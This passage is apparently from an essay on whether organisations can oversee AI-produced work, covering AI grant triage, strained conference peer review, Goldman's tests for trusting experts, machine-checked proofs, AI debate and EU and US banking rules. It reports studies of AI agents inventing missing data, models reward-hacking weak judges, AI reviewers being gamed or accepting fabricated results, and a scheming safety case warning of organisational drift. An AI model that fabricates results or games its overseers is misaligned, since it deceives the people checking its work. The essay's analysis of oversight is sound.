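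On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any human read them. The panel could still rank the other half, so CRANE could keep its promise about the final ranking. But no reviewer was accountable for the rejected half, because none had read it. The AI tool had real authority over those applications, even if the panel kept formal authority. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to look at all the applications again after a backlash.

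The size of the cut matters a great deal because the panel can still reject a weak application that triage lets through, but nobody will notice a good one that it drops. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) scored 2,267 British applications with several freely downloadable models. The best model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the panels' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If a tool agreed with a panel that weakly and scores followed a bell curve, dropping the bottom half of 100 applications would lose four or five of the panel's 12 favourites, compared with six if half were dropped at random. Dropping only the bottom tenth would lose fewer than one on average. CRANE's tool may have been far better than this, but any tool that makes mistakes will lose more good applications with a deeper cut.

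The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across the EU, forbids reviewers to delegate understanding or evaluating a proposal to AI (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). They may not have AI summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, or write a first draft of the review, even if the system runs on their own computer and nobody else sees the text. They may use AI to polish their language or look up information on the topic.

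The MIT Solve experiment supports part of this rule, because screeners who saw the AI's reasons for a rejection were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. The ERC also bans asking AI whether a finished review has missed anything important, which seems less risky. It rightly argues that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement, but a reviewer who has already formed an opinion is less likely to adopt the AI's, and might learn of a real omission.

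The rule does not reduce the workload. If every reviewer must read every word, the ERC can only cope with more applications by finding more reviewers or accepting fewer proposals for review. It has restricted resubmissions, which caused controversy, as Salmon (2026) mentions in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*.

Tired reviewers may also ignore limits on AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned large language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. Of those allowed limited help, 36.5 per cent admitted to at least one use that their policy prohibited.

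The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is between two sets of rules, and so many people broke them that it is weaker evidence about the effects of AI itself. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer, so whoever has to reconcile them has more to read.

### Reviewers and area chairs

At large computer science conferences, reviewers each write a report on a paper, and an area chair reads the reports and helps decide whether to accept it. Conferences have been fairly good at finding more reviewers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It also tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma,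 2026). The number of papers per committee member fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.

Area chairs are harder to find. Gan and Gan collected figures from two other big conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and NeurIPS. The figures below show the number of submissions per person listed in each role.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
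| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Submissions per reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Both conferences had more capacity in 2025 than in 2024 if we count only reviewers. ICLR more than doubled its list of reviewers in 2025, the first year it required authors to review in return for submitting. But the requirement did not cover area chairs, and ICLR had 823 of them when it would have needed about 1,000 to keep their load at 11.6 papers each. These counts come from lists of names, so they don't show how many hours anyone worked or how much they knew.

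Settling a disagreement between reviewers takes more expertise than writing a review. If one reviewer thinks a paper's main experiment is sound and another thinks it is worthless, the area chair has to work out which of them is right. A newcomer can write a useful report on the parts of a paper they understand, but will struggle to judge between two reviewers who may both know more than they do.

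New reviewers can also create more disputes to settle. Suppose, using invented rates, that reviewers used to disagree seriously about 30 per cent of papers, and that with many inexperienced reviewers the figure rises to 45 per cent. An area chair with 11.6 papers would have had three or four disputes to resolve, while one with 14.1 papers would now have more than six. The number of papers per chair has risen by about a fifth, but the number of disputes, which are the hardest part of the job, would have risen by four fifths. If the real rates are close to these, recruiting inexperienced reviewers moves much of the work to area chairs, who are already the scarcest people in the process.

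AI reviewers may have the same effect. AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-generated review in addition to at least two human reviews, and the system produced them all in less than a day. In a survey that Verma describes, about half of the committee members and chairs who responded agreed that the AI reviews found problems human reviewers would have missed. About one in seven said an AI review had changed their own assessment. Respondents also thought the AI made too much of minor issues. Somebody has to decide which criticisms matter, and that takes the same judgement as reconciling human reviewers. In Yusuf's study, too, the best AI model agreed with individual reviewers nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with individual panel members much less than those members agreed with each other.

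For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, of which only one may have no author qualified to review. In 2026, about 20 per cent of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of other papers. Requiring authors to review in return for submitting works only if they are able to review. If AI lets people write papers in fields they don't know, submissions grow without adding competent reviewers.

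ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. At the 2025 ratio of submissions to area chairs, ICLR would need over 4,200 area chairs.

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is much smaller. Its 99 committee members worried that they would no longer be able to discuss papers properly, because AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its list of submissions has 1,665, about 17 for each committee member.

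The STOC conference limits each author to five papers and requires authors to put their names on their work. It also posts every submission publicly, partly so that reviewers can use AI without leaking anything confidential. A grant panel could hardly post proposals publicly, because applicants would be giving away their ideas before they had the money to pursue them.

The most unusual requirement is a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and that reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Production quality doesn't count. The video partly restores what an overseer loses when there is no human author to question, although nobody can interrupt it to ask why. It also discourages careless submissions, because the author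 has to learn the material well enough to talk about it for at least 20 minutes.

The rule may lead STOC to reject a correct and important proof because its author can't explain it. This is defensible for a conference, since one of its purposes is to let researchers learn from each other. But a safety regulator couldn't approve a dam plan just because the operator explains it well, as the operator may still be wrong about the rock.

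### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Some of the growth in applications and papers clearly has causes other than AI. UKRI's figures cover seven years, so they begin before ChatGPT existed, and Salmon points out that tight finances put more pressure on researchers and universities to win grants. People whose applications fail may also apply again, so cutting the number of grants can increase the number of applications. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute much to it. Fast growth alone can leave a field with many newcomers and few experts.

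Rees and Wilsdon don't attribute the whole 57 per cent rise to AI, even though their analysis starts from the year ChatGPT was launched. They say it is not yet possible to pinpoint AI's part in it.

The theory conferences provide better evidence. Submissions to STOC were flat for two years and then doubled, even though the new rules made submitting more trouble. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 per cent in a single year. AI is a more likely explanation than gradual growth in the number of researchers, because the change was sudden and AI systems had just become much better at proving theorems. But submission counts don't show which papers AI wrote, and some researchers may have submitted more of their own work for fear of being overtaken.

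Which remedies will work depends on why there are more applications than experts can judge. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health made applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans impossible to enforce. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not stop the applications that people write themselves because funding is short. Limiting the number of applications or hiring more people to judge them works whether or not AI wrote the applications.

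### Work that AI developers have to approve

At leading AI developers, AI systems write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, and staff are responsible for approving this work. Unlike a conference, a developer controls how much it has to review, because the code comes from its own agents. If they write more than its reviewers can read, it can tell them to write less.

Suppose a team can properly examine 200 code changes a week and its agents produce 600. If the team held back the other 400 each week, its reviews would stay thorough, but after 13 weeks 5,200 changes would be waiting, and many would no longer fit the current version of the program. To avoid this backlog and keep reviews thorough, the team would have to slow the agents down. Otherwise, it could spend a third of the time on each change or let an automated check approve some of them.

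Anthropic chose an automated check for Claude Code users after observing that people rarely refused dangerous commands. But that evidence comes from customers and paid testers. A developer's own security engineers might do better because they know more and have more to lose, or worse because an agent working on a research system for days can make far more decisions than a tester sees in one session.

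The effects on a whole organisation over several years have so far only been forecast. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers describe a danger they call organisational drift, in which staff rely too heavily on a model already in use and the company's safety measures weaken as a result. A later, more capable model can then exploit the weaknesses. This can happen even if the first model has no bad intentions, and the reviewers add that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm.

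Drift could follow from greater autonomy. The engineer who approves an agent's work can follow most of the steps if the agent worked for ten minutes, but after two days of work the engineer sees a summary and some test results. If the next project builds on that one, the engineer approves work based on something nobody on the staff has fully understood. Each approval may be reasonable, given how well the earlier ones turned out.

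The reviewers identified routes to harm partly by brainstorming, and they present drift as something that could happen at Google DeepMind. Something similar did happen at the accounting firm AccComp, where staff relied on good software until they could no longer check it. But AccComp's software did the same job every year. An AI developer keeps replacing its models with more capable ones, so its reviewers have to keep up with the new models as well as preserve old skills. On the other hand, its staff study how AI systems fail, which accountants had no reason to do. A developer could check for drift by regularly testing its staff with planted errors.

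### Caps, triage, more reviewers or slower intake

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of each response. Suppose a panel has 400 hours for reading and spends four hours on each application, so it can review 100. Applications then rise to 157.

| Response | Applications read for four hours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | None | Each gets about two and a half hours |
| Cap submissions at 100 | 100 | Someone else decides which 57 to leave out |
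| Panel spends half an hour on each, then drops the weakest | About 80 | 77 rejected after half an hour |
| AI drops the weakest | 100 | 57 rejected unread |
| Recruit more reviewers | 157 | 228 more hours, and more disputes to settle |
| Postpone the surplus | 100 | The queue grows by 57 every round |

A cap on submissions is the surest way to protect reading time, provided it limits the right thing. ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author would have affected fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors in the previous year. STOC has a stricter limit of five, but its submissions still doubled. A limit per person can't prevent that if many more people submit one or two papers each. ICLR's organisers also worry that qualified researchers will lend their names to other people's papers to get round its rules. A limit per university avoids this but moves the funder's reading problem to universities, which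 may be less experienced at selecting proposals, according to an earlier review for UKRI quoted by Salmon.

AI triage looks best in the table if we ignore the people it rejects. It would be much easier to defend with one small change, which is to have a panel member spend half an hour on every application the AI would reject. The panel could still read about 92 applications in full, and nobody would be rejected unread. CRANE could have done this with modest effort. The check would work only if the panel member had enough knowledge and confidence to overrule the AI, which screeners in the MIT Solve experiment often lacked when they saw the AI's reasons.

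Having applicants assess each other makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of applications. In a UKRI pilot, it cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. That doesn't show the decisions were accurate, and applicants are judging their rivals. The method also depends on applicants understanding the field, and ICLR found that understanding missing in a fifth of its papers. It suits a specialised scheme with many qualified applicants better than one that attracts people using AI to write outside their own field.

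Slowing the intake is unpopular with funders and conflicts with UKRI's promise of faster decisions. Postponing applications doesn't help if they keep arriving at the same rate. Offering fewer, larger grants reduces the number of decisions, but each mistake costs more. An AI developer has the most freedom to slow down, because it can limit its agents' output to what its staff can examine. But it also has a strong reason not to, since a competitor that approves work without reading it will appear to be moving faster until something goes wrong.

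## Can a body oversee what it does not understand?

A grant panel that caps applications or recruits more reviewers still needs people who understand what they read. For some proposals it won't have any, no matter how much time it has. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what people in that position can do. He considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, but knows too little about their field to judge the question directly and has no time to learn. The novice may still be able to work out which expert deserves more trust.

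The water company's directors would face this problem if an AI system recommended delaying the ground survey and a consulting engineer objected. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help them.

### Five reasons to trust an expert

The directors could start with the arguments. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can check it and exoteric if novices can too. "The rock will withstand fast water" is esoteric for most directors, while "the last inspection asked for a ground survey" is exoteric. Even if most of the argument is esoteric, the directors can see whether each side answers the other's objections. If one side answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them. Such replies are even weaker evidence of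 expertise when they come from an AI system, which nearly always replies that way. Judging by speed would also count against the engineer, who might need a week to check a drawing carefully.

The directors could also count how many experts agree. Let H be the claim that the plan is sound, and let P(A | B) be the probability of A given B. If expert X believes H, the directors should multiply their odds on H by

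P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If expert Y agrees, they should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose each of two AI systems approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones, and the directors start with even odds that a plan is sound. One approval triples the odds, which raises the chance that the plan is sound to 75 per cent. If the second system's mistakes are independent of the first's, its approval raises the chance to 90 per cent. If the second system is a copy that always gives the same answer, its approval adds no evidence and the chance stays at 75 per cent. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement also adds no evidence if that expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

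In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that agreement can have value even when the experts are not independent, because people who follow an expert may have chosen that expert carefully. Two copies of one AI model did not choose each other, so this argument gives the directors little reason to count both.

Experts also vouch for each other through degrees, licences and ratings. An AI system's nearest equivalent is its score on standard tests. An engineer's licence covers a defined kind of work, but a high score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of how well a system judges spillways. The company that sells the system may also have chosen which scores to publish.

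Interests can distort advice even when the adviser is sincere. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns no fee, but its developer wants customers to like its answers, and the manager who wrote the prompt may have wanted a cheap plan. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when all the experts may have interests of their own. The directors could easily be in this situation, since the engineer may be hoping for the survey contract.

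Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy.

The water company could test an AI system in a way that a juror can't test an expert witness, by giving it hundreds of old dam plans overnight and comparing its advice with what happened. But its training data may include famous failures such as Oroville, so a good answer might come from memory. The results would also apply only to the version tested. Even if the system made no serious errors in 100 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 3 per cent. A board that judges four new plans a year would need 25 years to reach 100 cases, and longer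 to learn some of the outcomes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can rely on a proposal without trusting whoever made it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that there is no quick way to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

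*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic published the paper and the Lean code before any human mathematician had checked the proof. Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, also with a Lean version. People who can't follow either argument can still rely on both, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

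Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out that a person has to make sure the formal version hasn't dropped a condition or changed a definition. It also mentions that in some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, which makes adding the same as subtracting. The permanent then equals the determinant and is easy to calculate, so a proof for those systems has to use a different formula. Anthropic's paper claims the result "over every field", which includes those systems. A mathematician who knows about this exception will check how the formal theorem handles it, but someone who doesn't could accept a theorem about ordinary numbers as proof of the broader claim. Reading the theorem and its definitions is much less work than reading 73,000 lines, but the reader has to know the subject.

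The exact statement also matters in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official problem, in which a fluid that starts at rest develops a singularity. Since a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, the theorem concerns a fluid under an outside force. It does not settle whether a singularity can form without one.

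Most proposals can only partly benefit from this method. A computer might prove that a spillway can carry a certain flood if the rock is sound and the concrete matches the drawings, but it can't prove that the rock is sound.

### Tests and pilots

If nobody can prove that a proposal will work, an organisation can try it out. A trial can correct a misleading first impression, as it did for the AI-generated research ideas in the study by Si and colleagues. But it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include or that happen to occur. For example, there is about a 2 per cent chance that a once-in-a-century flood will occur during a two-year pilot of a patched spillway.

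A good test result can also be meaningless. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. When simply told to do the task, the agent made up this missing information from the other data. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver and then use the number of meetings to predict who leaves. Such a model has an accuracy of about 90 per cent or more, but only at reproducing the agent's own rule.

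Of the 15 people who submitted a working model, 11 made this mistake. Participants who left more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit something invalid. Those with more expertise in data science more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's work, and they tended to finish less. The study can't show how common the mistake is, because Ma and colleagues designed the task to provoke it and had only 20 participants. But a manager who compared only accuracy scores and finished pages would have preferred the invalid submissions.

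AI systems may also learn to pass a test without doing the work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, warns that a system may find it easier to exploit the research setup than to do honest research. It concludes that human experts are still vital for telling a breakthrough from an exploit.

### Hiring outside experts

An organisation that can't write a good test could pay someone who can, but to choose the right person it needs some idea of what could go wrong. The officials in the West Coast rail case hired outside advisers but none in finance, and the officials' costliest mistake was a financial one.

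Outside experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). An organisation that consults one expert may therefore get a verdict that another would have reversed. If it consults two, it may have to choose between them, which is the problem Goldman started with.

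Someone also has to interpret the advice. An engineer might report that a spillway is "stable under the assumed water pressures", which is reassuring only to a reader who can ask whether those pressures are realistic. Directors could get more out of an adviser by asking for predictions they can check, such as how deep a drill must go to reach sound rock. If several predictions prove correct, the directors have the start of a track record. This won't help with a decision due next month. An organisation that relies on outsiders for years may also lose its own skills, as NASA did.

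### AI reviewers

AI is a much cheaper source of second opinions, and some are very good. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues no human reviewer mentioned.

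However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, mostly because they misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of long documents or exaggerated minor problems.

AI reviewers are also easy to mislead. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), researchers rewrote the abstracts of 100 papers without changing the science. Their best method fooled AI reviewers about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first recommended rejection. The results come from two small, cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini, and the strongest models may do better. An applicant can also test many versions on the same AI system before submitting one, which is hardly possible with a human panel.

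In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent wrote papers with fabricated results, and AI reviewers accepted many of them, sometimes after pointing out signs of fabrication. A person who read only the recommendations would have missed those warnings. Telling the reviewers to be more careful was not enough to fix the problem. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that AI reviewers seem to favour AI-written papers mainly because they are too lenient with weak work of any kind. If so, they are least reliable on weak proposals, which an overseer most needs to reject.

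A company that uses one AI system to draft plans and another to review them also risks both overlooking the same things. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised the same issues in 21 per cent of comparisons, against 3 per cent for human reviewers. The three AI systems came from different developers, so buying the reviewer from a second supplier may not help much. The overlap is only indirect evidence that the systems miss the same things, and the limit of five criticisms per AI review may have increased it by leading each system to choose the most obvious ones.

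People who all read the same AI review may also stop judging independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement, but a chair who took that agreement for greater certainty could be badly misled.

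### Debate between AI systems

One AI reviewer gives a novice a single opinion to accept or reject. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less expert judge decides between them. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. If one system argues that the ground survey can wait, the other has an incentive to find the borehole log that shows weathered rock. The directors then judge one page of the log instead of a sixty-page plan. In Goldman's terms, a good debate reduces an esoteric dispute to an exoteric claim, or nearly one.

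*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early experiments with debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see the text and the judge could not, but it did not reliably help when judges had the same information as the debaters. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, rather than from the judge weighing arguments.

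More recent studies with people are more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about Covid-19 were true. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen answer, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The adviser did the most damage in the 140 conversations where it was wrong and the person had started out right, after which only 49 per cent of the answers were still correct. A real adviser would be wrong much less often, but when it was wrong, a board with one AI system and no expert of its own would have just as little protection.

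Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on scientific topics that few people know about. They deliberately recruited about as many people with mistaken beliefs as with correct ones. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser again made no improvement. The gain is large, but guessing would have given 50 per cent. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

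Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges weaker than the debaters, and most gained little or nothing. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. An organisation therefore can't assume that a cheap AI judge will be able to replace people.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps an AI judge. One AI system proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second said whether it agreed and why. The debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. The first critique provided nearly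 all the benefit, so a company could skip the later rounds. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the MIT Solve screeners may also have done less checking of their own when they saw the AI's explanations.

Debaters can also learn to exploit a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker model judged correct. The model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic arguing against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. In early trials, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words, which also kept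 it from explaining complicated objections properly. The researchers could see these effects because they knew the right answers, whereas a board judging a dam plan does not know them.

The method also weakens as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. The stronger systems were rated 400 points higher on the scale used for chess, a gap at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games, and the rates fell further for even stronger systems.

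None of these experiments tested a further limit of debate, because the researchers gave the debaters a question or an answer to argue about. In a dam plan, the most important issue may be one that neither system raises. If they argue only about the concrete, for example, somebody has to notice that they haven't discussed the rock beneath the dam.

### Is in-house expertise becoming unnecessary?

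The best case for doing without in-house experts is that AI systems may soon judge most proposals better than any expert an organisation could hire. GPT-5.2 already outscored the best human reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues, and newer models have since replaced it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey, with 5,834 responses, taken after the AAAI conference's trial of AI reviews. Authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Human experts also make serious mistakes. Those at Oroville misjudged the rock for decades. A small council that can't afford a specialist in crowd movement could pay for an AI system with a good record and follow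 its advice, as passengers board aircraft they don't know how to inspect.

This evidence depends on experts. We know how good GPT-5.2's criticisms were only because scientists from the right fields spent 469 hours rating them. Without such people, nobody would notice if the next model were worse. But these experts do not have to work for the organisation that uses the results. A few central institutes could test AI systems for everyone, just as a regulator's inspectors do checks that passengers rely on.

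A stronger reply is that somebody has to decide whether a general result applies to a particular case. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, everyone could read in the instructions that the data didn't show who had left the company, but people needed some knowledge of statistics to see that this made an accuracy of 90 per cent meaningless. A second AI system might well have flagged this, but the manager would then have had two conflicting assessments, and adding a third system would only have postponed the problem. Eventually the organisation needs either a person who can check the disputed claim or a record of outcomes good enough to make checking unnecessary.

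In programming, an organisation can build such a record within weeks, and in mathematics Lean can check each proof directly. Organisations in these fields can probably manage with far fewer experts than they have now, provided they keep some who can say what a program should do or a theorem should state. A dam owner can't collect enough outcomes in one career to know how often an AI system is wrong about foundations, so it has much more reason to keep an engineer who can read a borehole log.

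## How can competent oversight be required and kept?

A dam owner may have good reason to keep an engineer who can read a borehole log, but still decide to save the salary because people downstream would bear much of the harm if the dam failed. Laws and regulators can take that choice away, depending on what they require. Some rules require only that a person take part in a decision, so a company can comply by having an unqualified employee approve it. Stricter rules require that the person be qualified when appointed. A few require regular proof that the person can still do the job.

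### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they behave oddly, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

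The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, two overseers may each rely on the other to study a proposal. Separate checks make that harder, although both people could still trust the system too much.

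The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. This is a strong rule on paper, because an expert without authority would not satisfy it, but it does not specify what these people must be competent to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either the person or the system could alone. Someone who can take over from a failed system may still be bad at noticing that it has failed.

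Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An accountant at AccComp who was competent in 2008 would still have had the same qualifications in 2015, even after forgetting much of the task.

*Article 4* covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, now requires only measures to support the development of "AI literacy", and organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU justified the change by saying that the old duty burdened companies, especially small ones. Because the old duty already depended on what an organisation could manage, an independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus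 on AI*, slightly overstates the change when it describes a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Neither version would have helped the water company's board much, because a person can understand how AI systems fail without knowing anything about spillways.

The amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26, which contain the Act's clearest requirement for competent overseers, without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Even once the articles apply, they may not cover a general-purpose AI system that someone asks to draft a dam maintenance plan, because the Act's list covers components that keep the water supply safe, not maintenance documents.

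Enforcement will be difficult too. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility for automation bias on suppliers, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A supplier can display a warning on the screen but can't control how many cases an employer expects each person to review in a day.

Regulators need their own experts to judge any of this. Under the amendment's preamble, the European Commission should give its AI Office enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. But the preamble isn't binding, and the same passage leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

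### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors had a more developed standard for the mathematical models that banks use to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In guidance from 2011, they called for "effective challenge" by objective, informed people who could identify a model's weaknesses and get it changed, which they said depended on incentives, competence and influence. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of mortgages will default, for example, a challenger needs the competence to ask whether the data include a year when house prices fell, an incentive to raise the problem, and the influence to stop the bank from using the model until someone answers.

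The guidance also advised banks to keep as much in-house knowledge as possible of the models they bought, in case the supplier went out of business. If outsiders tested a model, someone at the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

A bank can have the right committees and still lack competent oversight. In January 2012 reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much a London trading portfolio might lose. The bank's own task force later reported that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The bank had model reviewers, as the guidance advised, but they missed this error, which probably made the portfolio look safer than it was. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, mostly for other reasons.

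In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC, which supervises national banks, adds that the guidance does not cover generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

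The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework didn't suit large language models but objects that nothing has replaced it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge these systems, as part of their general duty to check that banks are sound. If so, a bank still needs people competent to challenge its AI systems, but it no longer has a written standard for what counts as adequate challenge.

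### Relying on other people's work

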